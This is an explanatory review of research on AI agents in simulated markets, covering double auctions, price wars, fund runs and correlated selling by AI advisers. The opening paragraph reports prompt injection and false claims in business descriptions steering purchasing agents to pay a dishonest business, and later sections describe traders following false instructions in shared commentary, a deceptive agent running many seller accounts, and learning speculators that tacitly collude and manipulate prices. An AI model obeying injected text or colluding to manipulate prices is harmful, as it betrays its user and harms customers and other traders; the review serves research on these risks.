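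Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards or thousands of happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most technical method was prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive injection. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also fell for fake awards and popularity claims. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the failure rates need to be measured again before anyone applies them to current agents.

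### Can language models run a double auction?

Most stock exchanges use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can both name prices, called bids and asks respectively. The exchange shows the highest bid and the lowest ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader can improve on the best price from its own side, or accept the best price from the other side and trade at once.

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people in a double auction soon trade near the competitive price, even when each knows only their own value or cost. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) describes this as a well-documented result that holds even with few traders, though it has lacked a theoretical explanation.

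In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with LLM agents. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. At the competitive price of $2.00, six pairs trade and the total surplus is $7.50. The program repeatedly picked a random agent that had not yet traded and let it make an offer, up to 300 times per round. The researchers ran ten five-round experiments with each model.

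To measure convergence, Struski and colleagues used Smith's coefficient:

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

P₀ is the competitive price, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the actual prices around it. If P₀ is $2.00, two trades at $1.80 and $2.20 average $2.00, but α is 10 because both prices are 10% off. A market that has converged has an α near zero.

| Traders | α in round 1 | α in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Share of surplus in round 5 |
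|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | $2.03 | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved steadily closer to the competitive price, and its final dispersion was still three times that of humans. Struski and colleagues warn against attributing this to the model's size, because they did not set out to test the effect of size.

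The larger models lost surplus mainly because they were slow to trade. Agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the spread had almost closed, whereas Gemini agents would accept a spread of about $0.50. At a cent per turn, closing a gap of one dollar takes 100 of the 300 turns, so rounds often ended before agents had made all the profitable trades. The prompt's instructions were to get the best possible price and maximise profit, with no guidance on weighing a better price against the risk of not trading. More turns would probably have produced more trades, as Struski and colleagues accept, but a slow market still wastes surplus before those trades happen.

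Prices above the competitive level and repeated one-cent undercutting do not by themselves show that LLM sellers are colluding, though some researchers treat them as signs of it. That inference assumes that sellers who were not colluding would reach the competitive price. In this auction, Gemini agents traded 12% above it in the last round, and collusion is an unlikely reason because eleven sellers faced eleven buyers who could hold out for less. Most agents also traded in one-cent steps as a matter of course. GPT-5.4 agents usually traded below the competitive price, so the error does not always favour sellers. An investigator would first need to know how the same model prices when it cannot collude. The forced price cuts in Calvano's experiments avoid this problem because they test for punishment directly.

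### Sellers that undercut one another into bankruptcy

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market called "The Crash" in which firms can go broke, unlike traders in the double auction. Five firms run by LLM agents sell an identical good for 365 simulated days. Every day, each firm sets its price and buys stock at $1 a unit. About 30 customers then arrive, and each looks at three randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with $500, pays $2 a day in overhead plus a daily tax of 5% on its cash, and leaves the market for good once its cash falls below zero.

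| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times cost. GPT-5.4 firms followed a similar path. The Claude firms kept a modest margin and all survived. Each model had only three runs, or 15 firms, but a difference between 13 bankruptcies and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

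Firms in this market must charge more than the $1 unit cost to survive. If each customer buys one unit, a firm with a fifth of the customers sells six a day and needs a price of $1.33 just to cover its overhead. In the textbook result, competition between identical sellers brings the price down to unit cost, which would bankrupt every firm here. A firm that always sold at exactly $1 would have nothing left for overhead or tax and would run out of money in about 51 days.

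A firm's share of customers also depends on how many firms each customer sees. If each customer sees one firm, every firm gets a fifth of the customers whatever it charges. If each sees three, the cheapest firm gets 60% of them, the next two get 30% and 10%, and the two most expensive get none as long as the others have stock. If each sees all five, the cheapest firm gets every customer.

Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the crash with "stabilising firms", which are prompted never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, making three of the five firms stabilising reduced bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%. When customers saw all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if all were stabilising. Karten and colleagues conclude that letting customers compare more prices intensifies undercutting. When all firms are stabilising,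 the demand rule alone may explain the failures, since a firm that holds its price well above cost still sells nothing if a competitor is one cent cheaper.

### One seller with many names

The second market in Agent Bazaar is about honesty. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, but a single dishonest agent runs several of the seller accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The agent uses these accounts to sell poor cars as better ones, and it varies the writing style so that the listings look unrelated. A poor car is worth $5,000, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000.

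Buyers rate sellers after each purchase, and a seller's reputation is the share of positive ratings among its last ten. When an account's reputation drops below 30%, the dishonest agent abandons it and opens a new one with a starting reputation of 80%. A person could do the same, but a language model can write convincing listings under many names much more easily.

Buyers avoided most of the fraud. Dishonest accounts took less than 5% of revenue when they made up a quarter of all accounts, and 10% to 17% when they made up three quarters. But buyers also became wary of everyone, and their purchase attempts fell from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers lost business too. Karten and colleagues then prompted buyers running on Gemini to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation. With half the accounts dishonest, this cut the dishonest share of revenue by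 roughly 30%.

### Scoring and training the agents

Karten and colleagues combine both markets in an Economic Alignment Score:

score = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p]

- *b* is the share of firms that go bankrupt, and *v* is how much prices fluctuate.
- *d* is the rate at which buyers detect dishonest accounts, and *f* is the rate at which they buy from them.
- *m* is the market's survival rate.
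- *p* is the agents' profit.

They scale each component against the best-scoring model, so adding a model to the comparison can change the scores of all the others.

They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5, a small 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for good outcomes in simulated markets where it played against copies of its untrained self. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Stability improved more than detection of dishonest accounts, which rose only from 88% to 92%. During training, survival in "The Crash" rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. No ordinary firms survived at first, but 68% did once they shared the market with trained ones.

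The score leaves out the price that customers pay in "The Crash". Karten and colleagues call *m* the welfare component, but it measures survival. Five firms that agreed to charge a monopoly price would rarely go bankrupt, would keep prices steady and would earn large profits, so they would score well. The prompt for stabilising firms even instructs them not to match price cuts, the behaviour that worries economists who study collusion. Customers are better off paying $2 to several stable firms than $3.42 to a lone survivor, but a regulator could not use the score to tell a healthy market from a cartel. Karten and colleagues also tested the trained model in the kinds of market used to train it, so its advantage might shrink elsewhere.

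### A tourist boom that stopped at the till

Sellers can also fail to change prices at all. Regmi and colleagues tested this in their simulated town in Nepal, where 100 agents work, shop and run businesses. They compared two-week runs with few and many tourists:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
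| Businesses that sold anything | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items that changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | No clear change |

More businesses made sales in the busy runs than in the quiet ones, and each sold more. Wages and prices hardly changed, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20% as revenue rose. Residents' spending hardly changed either. Tourists spent 87,639 rupees in the quiet runs and 1,133,633 in the busy ones, and subtracting this from revenue leaves about 202,000 and 203,000 rupees spent by residents.

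This does not show that an economy of AI agents must have rigid prices. Owners could change prices and wages, but agents used the price tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, and every menu came with prices already filled in. Regmi and colleagues suggest that a prompt reminding owners that they can raise wages might restore the link, but they did not test this.

The wealth ranking of the town's agents changed more in longer runs. After two weeks, it was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation fell to 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks and to 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped after two weeks, as many do, would have concluded that agents keep their place in the ranking. The longer runs all had a normal number of tourists, so they cannot be used to tell whether wages and prices would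 eventually have responded to a boom.

Time may not be enough for that, because these agents were poor at learning from failure. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of conversations. The agents received the same error message thousands of times and kept sending invitations.

### Competition between AI search services

Customers who learn from experience can give an advantage to whichever service they try first. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten users who choose among AI services that answer factual questions. At each step, five users ask one question each. Each of them picks a service based on past preferences, with a little random exploration, then updates those preferences according to whether the answer was correct.

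Kim and colleagues ran two versions with the same seven models, with a different model joining after 100 of the 200 steps in each. Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven in an ordinary test, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half when it was present from the start, but only 36.0% when it joined late. Its competitors in that half were the same in both versions. If market share simply followed test scores, Qwen3 would have received 28.9% in both cases.

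A service must answer questions to earn users' trust, but users bring their questions to services they already trust. A user who has had good answers from one service tries the others less often and is less likely to discover a better one. A service's growth depends on its current market share, as in the replicator equation.

DeepSeek V3.2, a model of middling accuracy, gained nothing from an early start. Its share was 11.6% when it started at the beginning and 12.0% when it joined late. An early start may therefore help only a service that is good enough to keep the users it attracts. However, with ten users and two versions, a few lucky answers could shift the shares considerably. The users also ignore price and speed, and nobody tells them when a better service arrives, whereas a real newcomer could advertise.

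### Why prices come out too high or too low

Across these simulations, similar models charged far too much, sold below cost or left prices alone. The markets differ in several ways at once:

| Simulation | Costs and customers | Information | Length | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4 sellers in the pricing experiments | No bankruptcy; a price cut wins only some customers | Results of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices | 300 rounds | Too high |
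| Double auction (Struski and colleagues) | No bankruptcy; one unit per trader | All offers so far | 5 rounds | Above or below, depending on the model |
| "The Crash" (Karten and colleagues) | Overhead, tax and bankruptcy; the cheapest firm wins most customers | Competitors' latest prices; own last three days | 365 days | With two of three models, below cost and then over three times cost |
| Town (Regmi and colleagues) | Menus start with prices filled in | Agents' surroundings and memories | Mostly 2 weeks | Almost unchanged |

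Costs and customer behaviour explain much of the difference between the GPT-4 sellers and "The Crash". A GPT-4 seller that ignores a small price cut keeps most of its customers, whereas a firm in "The Crash" can lose all of them and go bankrupt. Bankruptcy also explains how one market can produce both errors. Undercutting drives competitors out, and because no new firms enter, the survivor can then charge what it likes. An average price over the whole year could hide both phases.

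Comparisons within a single study give firmer evidence about the effects of information, because fewer other conditions change. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran a small double auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously. Agents learned only how the traders ranked by value or cost in one version, and saw the exact figures in another. Exact figures reduced the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved from 94.6% to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7. An agent that knows the other side's limit may try to take nearly all of the gain. If a buyer values a good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40, the seller might ask for 70 while the buyer offers 50, and a gain of 40 is lost. When two agents bartered goods instead, exact figures raised the share of gains achieved from 72.1% to 85.6%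 with Claude Sonnet 5 but lowered it from 97.7% to 90.8% with GPT-6 Sol.

The form in which a seller receives information can determine whether its prices are high or low. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the sales and theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period kept prices well above cost. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and, every 25 periods, assigned probabilities to a list of prices, from which the program drew. When two of these agents competed, their prices fell towards cost. Bichler and colleagues explain that these agents take a failed attempt at a high price as a sign that the price is bad, so they shift towards lower ones. An agent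 with the full history can see that its rival might raise its price too. The two designs differ in several respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one.

A longer simulation gives agents time to build up high prices or drive one another out of the market, but the outcome also depends on how much the agents remember. Unlike the GPT-4 sellers, firms in "The Crash" saw only three days of their own history, too little to include their losses from a price war a month earlier. In the double auction, the limit on turns meant that agents that changed their prices by a cent at a time ran out of chances to trade.

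Instructions can also move outcomes in either direction. Adding a few words about profitability raised the GPT-4 sellers' prices. Stabilising firms charged more than cost because they were instructed to. In the double auction, buyers and sellers were each instructed to get the best price for themselves, which produced stalemate more than high prices.

None of these factors explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms survived in the same market where most Gemini 3 Flash firms failed. The model matters, but the same model can do better in one market than in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents achieved 97% of the possible gains in Erdogan's small auction when they knew only the rankings, and between 58% and 83% in Struski's larger one, where they could keep waiting for a better price.

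## Financial market simulations and correlated behaviour

When investors misjudge a share independently, some overvalue it and others undervalue it, so many of their mistakes cancel out in the price. Mistakes cancel out less in a monoculture, where many participants rely on the same or similar models and so tend to make the same errors. Several groups of researchers have simulated financial markets to learn how much this matters when AI agents trade, and what else could make these agents sell at the same time.

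### The limit on diversification

Suppose n traders each estimate the value of a share, and the price reflects the average of their estimates. Each trader's error has variance s, which measures how widely it scatters. Any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Their covariance is r × s.

The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the result is

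[n × s + n(n − 1) × r × s] / n² = s × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With s = 1, r = 0.4 and ten traders, the variance of the traders' average is 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46. If the ten traders' errors were independent, it would be 0.10. With a million traders and the same correlation, the variance is still 0.40, because a larger n shrinks only the second term. However large this market grows, its average is no more accurate than that of 2.5 independent traders (1/0.4).

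The floor is r × s, so it also depends on how large the individual errors are. If a better model halves s to 0.5 while r rises to 0.6, the floor falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A higher correlation therefore does not by itself show that a market has become riskier.

### Do different language models trade alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this correlation for seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged its five answers to each scenario. They then estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response. They compared what remained, the model's response to everything else, across all 21 pairs of models.

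The remainders were more alike when both models were more capable. Capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 47.5% when they used a rating based on people's votes between competing answers. Almost all of this came from capability, since models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models learn to detect the same features because companies train them on overlapping data with similar objectives. They also suggest that tuning models towards answers people prefer may give them all a similar way of responding. They did not test either explanation.

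The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a provider effect. The result for capability is stronger, but the 21 pairs are not independent observations because each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their measured correlation even if they had the same biases. The remainders are also not purely errors, since two good models ought to respond in the same way to any useful information in analysts' views.

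From these correlations, Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over any number of models cannot reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That corresponds to an r of about 0.48. They show that r rises with capability, but they don't show whether s falls enough to offset the rise.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

The researchers also put language models into a simulated market for a single share. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two thirds. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and the LLM agents see a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. All the LLM agents in a market use the same language model.

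With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as LLM agents replaced noise traders. In markets with only LLM agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three, but it corrected mispricing more slowly because it traded the most cautiously.

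In another experiment, every agent also read the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. Vague, conflicting commentary did little harm. The researchers then used commentary in which every piece claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believes an estimate of 120 is 25% too high will aim for a price of 96. When all traders were LLM agents, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the gap with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value with the vague commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so with the false commentary.

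Accurate shared information reduces everyone's errors, but when all the agents rely on the same false information, they make the same error, and averaging their estimates doesn't remove it. This experiment doesn't show that a monoculture of models caused the damage, because all the agents read the same false claims. A market with seven different models would also have failed if all seven had relied on those claims.

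### Traders that follow instructions

The false commentary included an instruction, and language models tend to follow instructions even when this loses money. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found this tendency in a simulated stock exchange with dividends and a full record of outstanding orders. A few sentences in the prompt give each agent its role, such as value investor or market maker.

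Lopez-Lira tested how the roles affected decisions by varying the price from a tenth of the share's value to 3.5 times its value and holding everything else constant. Value investors tended to buy when the share was cheap and sell when it was expensive. Momentum traders responded less to value and more to recent price movements. The agents took market conditions into account but kept to their strategies even when they lost money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models do not inherently maximise profit.

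Prompts can make trades more or less alike. A single language model can supply both sides of a market if its users give it opposing roles, so sharing a model need not lead to similar trades. But a popular app that gives every customer's agent the same standard prompt could produce a large block of similar traders. Agents that follow their instructions also weaken the selection that ecological models of trading strategies rely on, because an agent told to follow trends will keep doing so until its owner intervenes or its money runs out.

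### A run on an investment fund

Investors can also act alike because each fears what the others will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, studied this with a fund that has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide at the same moment whether to redeem their share or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay out 1, however, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

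2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the economic fundamentals, on a scale from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems, exactly 1.00 when 20 others redeem, and 0.79 when all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay only if it expects fewer than 20 others to redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, in theory, either everyone stays because they expect others to stay, or everyone redeems because they expect others to redeem.

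Anand and colleagues replaced the 30 investors first with Q-learning agents and then with LLM agents running on DeepSeek's R1. Both kinds behaved as theory predicts when θ was very low or very high. In the intermediate range, the Q-learning agents all switched from redeeming to staying at the same value of θ, about 0.56. An investor that assumed each of the others was equally likely to redeem or stay would also switch at that value.

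Some LLM agents redeemed and others stayed, although they all used the same model and the same prompt at the setting that minimises randomness. According to their written reasoning, some expected the other agents to choose the outcome that was best for all, while others expected them to play safe or treated the other agents' choices as a coin toss. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the software were enough to make their reasoning and choices diverge.

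### How learning from losses causes redemptions

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff from staying unchanged. The LLM agents calculated this average and behaved almost exactly as they had without default risk. The Q-learning agents redeemed far more often, and kept doing so up to a θ of about 0.85, where staying is better whatever the others do.

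These agents update their estimate of what staying is worth with the rule

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.60 on average. If an agent's estimate is 1.60 and the fund defaults, the estimate falls to 1.44. After five defaults in a row it is 0.94, less than the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming, so the agent redeems. Any given series of five rounds has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being all defaults, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once the agent redeems, it can find out that staying usually pays well only through random experiments, which become increasingly rare. Its redemptions also reduce the payoff of those who stay, so their estimates fall too.

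Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that is burned once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Two further tests support this explanation. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default, with the average return unchanged, the point at which the agents switched to staying fell by about 0.2, and they no longer redeemed when staying was clearly better. Agents that gave less weight to each new payoff took longer to begin redeeming. Anand and colleagues note that constant experimentation would make the agents' estimates more accurate but consider it unrealistic because it costs money.

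The LLM agents avoid this trap because their prompt includes the payoffs and probabilities. This difference in information explains at least part of the gap between the two kinds of agent. An LLM agent that had to judge a fund from its own past gains and losses might also overreact to defaults.

### How serious is poor coordination?

Disagreement among LLM agents is costly but may be less harmful than a run. If θ is 0.6 and 15 of the 30 investors redeem, those who stay receive 1.07, compared with 1.20 if everyone stays and 0.79 for a lone investor who stays when all the others redeem. The number of redemptions may also be fairly predictable. If 30 agents each had an independent 50% chance of redeeming, between 10 and 20 would do so about 96% of the time.

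The share of pessimistic agents can change with small details of the set-up, which is a problem for fund managers. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from the prompt, the agents expected better outcomes and redeemed less. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious.

Giving each LLM agent slightly different information solved the coordination problem. Each agent saw a private estimate of θ, with a small random error, instead of θ itself. At a θ of 0.55, all 30 agents reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below a certain threshold, and across the whole range of θ the agents' decisions closely matched theory. However, the prompt described exactly how the estimates were generated, which investors in a real crisis are not told, and some agents recognised the problem as a standard one in game theory.

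All of these LLM agents used a single model. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) covers seven models in simulated bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding campaigns. Coordination failures occurred across the models, so they are not unique to DeepSeek's R1. Changing the rules of interaction helped some models much more than others.

### Automatic selling in client accounts

A run in the ECB experiment depends on what agents expect or have learned. Agents can also sell together because they follow the same risk rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a future in which AI advisers manage the savings of millions of clients. Each adviser forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured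 to set how similar their views are. Share prices depend on both the advisers' trades and returns drawn from 1990 to 2022.

Half of the advisers use a volatility target, which is 12% a year for a client who normally keeps 60% of their savings in shares. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 24%, they halve the shareholding. Three in ten advisers also halve it after a loss of 15%. All of them estimate volatility with the same method, so many sell on the same days, which moves prices further and raises the next estimate.

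Kohli measures joint selling by how far the advisers' own trades push the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. In those periods, the market falls by at least 0.62% if the advisers manage 1% of it, 1.41% if they manage 5%, and 2.16% if they manage 15%. Kohli also simulated traditional automated advisers that hold the same views but review each client only once a month, on different days. Joint selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI advisers, although the estimates for individual market shares are imprecise.

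Kohli then tested ways to reduce joint selling when the advisers manage 5% of the market:

| Measure | Change in joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular language models instead of one dominant one | About 0% |
| More personalised views | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to each adviser's views | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Widely varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
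| Limit on the advisers' total daily trading after heavy flows | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a medium limit together | −63% |

The last combination had no measurable cost to clients, and its trading limit took effect on only 0.7% of days. The best measure for reducing joint selling depended on the advisers' risk rule. When all advisers had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced joint selling by 65%, and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When they all sold after losses instead, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

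### Why more model providers did not help

The first row of the table is surprising, because the advisers' views were far from independent. One chatbot accounts for 80.5% of worldwide use in the data Kohli relies on. Kohli calculates that this makes the correlation between two clients' views about 0.49, so even millions of clients amount to only about 2.0 independent investors (1/0.49). Complete diversity of providers would raise this to just 3.5, because the views of different models are also correlated.

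These views hardly affect how much the advisers sell in total, because an adviser that comes to prefer one company usually buys its shares by selling another's. Shared views therefore cause crowding in individual shares. The market as a whole falls when risk rules require many advisers to hold fewer shares overall.

This conclusion might change if language models' advice often became pessimistic about the whole market at once, and Kohli's test of false information suggests that it would. When a false signal made the advisers using one model pessimistic, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that model served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the signal reached every model, having ten equal providers made no difference. More providers therefore protect against a fault in one model, but not against shared risk rules or false information that reaches every model.

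Kohli tested how the advisers might behave in a crisis by adding them to records of past crises. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, the 39.7% crash would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The combined measures reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, an estimate so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. In 2008, the advisers would have made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point. The advisers are therefore a danger mainly in sudden crashes.

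The combined measures reduced joint selling by 59% to 70% under 14 sets of alternative assumptions. All 14 represent other investors only through a formula for how trades move prices, so no bargain hunters step in when prices fall, and nobody profits by trading ahead of sales that the advisers have spread over five days. The size of the problem also depends on how many advisers Kohli gave automatic selling rules and how similar their settings were. Data on firms' actual settings would show whether the model exaggerates the problem.

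### Speculators that exploit trend followers

The advisers in Kohli's model don't try to profit from moving the market. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) studies speculators that might. Its Q-learning agents receive information about an asset's value and learn how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price, which reduces the profit other speculators can make from the same information. The agents learned to hold back without communicating, and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices then contained less information about the asset's value.

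Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the agents kept profits high in two ways. When random trading was light, each agent held back because trading heavily would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. This resembles the punishment of price cuts that Calvano and colleagues found among sellers. When random trading was heavy, the agents gave up on bold strategies after a few bad experiences, which is similar to the hot stove effect. This caution raises the agents' profits because they all trade less, whereas in the ECB's fund caution lowers the agents' payoff. At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism kept profits high.

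*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up study by the same researchers, used agents that can also plan by predicting how their trades will affect later market conditions. The market included investors who follow trends and, according to the Luohan Academy's abstract, arbitrageurs (traders who bet against mispricing) with limits on what they could do.

The agents learned to manipulate the price together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110. The speculators buy early and keep buying until the price passes 110. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to 120. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to 110. The speculators gain, the trend followers lose, and the price swings much more than the news justifies. Goldstein reports that the agents did this without communicating.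 The agents' planning appears to matter, because agents that only reacted to past results did not produce this pattern.

Goldstein argues that such results should carry over well to real markets, since AI agents cannot tell an experiment from a real market. That removes one weakness of experiments with people, but the simulated market may still be unrealistic. Like Eschenbaum's pricing programs, the speculators might fail to coordinate with rivals they had not trained with. The scheme also needs trend followers with money to lose, so manipulation would become less profitable if their clients withdrew funds after repeated losses. Scholl and colleagues' market suggests that this could take many years.

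### Which explanations fit together?

These models place the source of fragility in different parts of a market:

| Model | Type of agent | Source of fragility | Conditions in which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | LLM agents | Shared errors | Everyone receives the same false information |
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning agents | Past losses | Staying invested occasionally brings a large loss |
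| Anand and colleagues | LLM agents | Different expectations of others | Either outcome could sustain itself |
| Kohli | Fixed rules | Automatic execution | Volatility rises suddenly |
| Dou, Goldstein and Ji | Q-learning agents that plan | Joint manipulation | Trend followers react to price rises |

Several of these effects could occur in the same crisis. A false report could make many LLM agents sell, and the fall in prices could raise volatility and trigger automatic risk rules. Programs that learn from losses could then avoid the market long after the report had been corrected. Speculators that plan ahead would also find it easy to exploit LLM agents told to follow trends, if these agents keep to their strategy at a loss as Lopez-Lira's did. No simulation has yet combined these elements, so nobody knows whether they would reinforce or partly offset one another.

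Ross and colleagues found correlated behaviour among different models, while Anand and colleagues found that copies of a single model made opposite choices. These findings could both hold if models share a general tendency but split when a decision is close. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which hides much of the variation within a model. The fund game puts agents close to the point where staying and redeeming are equally good, so a small difference can reverse the decision. An estimate of r from ordinary trading conditions may therefore be a poor guide to a run.

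The disagreement over remedies is harder to resolve. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), argue mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a shared foundation model exposes all the agents that use it to a common risk, which adding more agents does not dilute. According to Kohli, they call for structural measures to prevent this risk in advance. Kohli accepts that the common risk exists but concludes that firms should vary and slow down their automatic risk rules, because more model providers would not reduce market-wide selling. Kohli's measures are the better response when these rules cause firms to sell at the same time. If the main danger is that a widely used model fails or is attacked, the number of providers does matter, as Kohli's test shows.

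Adding random variety doesn't reliably prevent agents from acting together either. Small differences in information stopped Anand's Q-learning agents from all redeeming at once, but random noise in the advisers' views increased joint selling in Kohli's model. The Q-learning agents based their decisions on their private information, so varying that information also varied their decisions. In Kohli's model, sales are triggered by risk rules that respond to volatility, and these rules all still responded to the same volatility despite the noise in the advisers' views.

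The models conflict most directly over whether AI traders make prices more accurate. In Ross's market, LLM agents with good information moved the price closer to the true value, and adding more of them moved it closer still. In the market of Dou and colleagues, well-informed agents limited their trading and left prices less accurate. Ross's agents had not trained together and decided afresh each round, while Dou's had learned over many rounds how their rivals would react. The result that applies to a real market therefore depends on whether its traders learn from repeated dealings with the same rivals. An experiment could test this by putting both kinds of agent into one market with the same information.

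## Experiments that change the rules and keep the agents

To measure how a simulated market's rules affect its outcomes, an experimenter has to change only the rules and keep the same agents, costs and instructions. Researchers have done this for trading rules, penalties against collusion and the status of copied software. In a related group of models, the rule-makers are also actors with their own costs and incentives.

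### One market under five trading rules

Chupilkin gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 for one unit each, and four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Three trades yield the largest possible surplus:

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 70 + 45 + 5 = 120

A fourth trade would lose 35, because the last buyer values the good at 50 and the last seller's cost is 85. Any single price between 65 and 70 leads to the three efficient trades. The agents traded under five different rules:

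- *Call market:* everyone submits a sealed bid or ask. The program matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask.
- *Continuous double auction:* agents arrive one at a time in random order. Each has a single turn per round, in which it can accept an offer, post one or pass.
- *Posted offer:* sellers post prices, and all buyers then simultaneously choose one seller or pass.
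- *Posted bid:* buyers post prices, and sellers choose.
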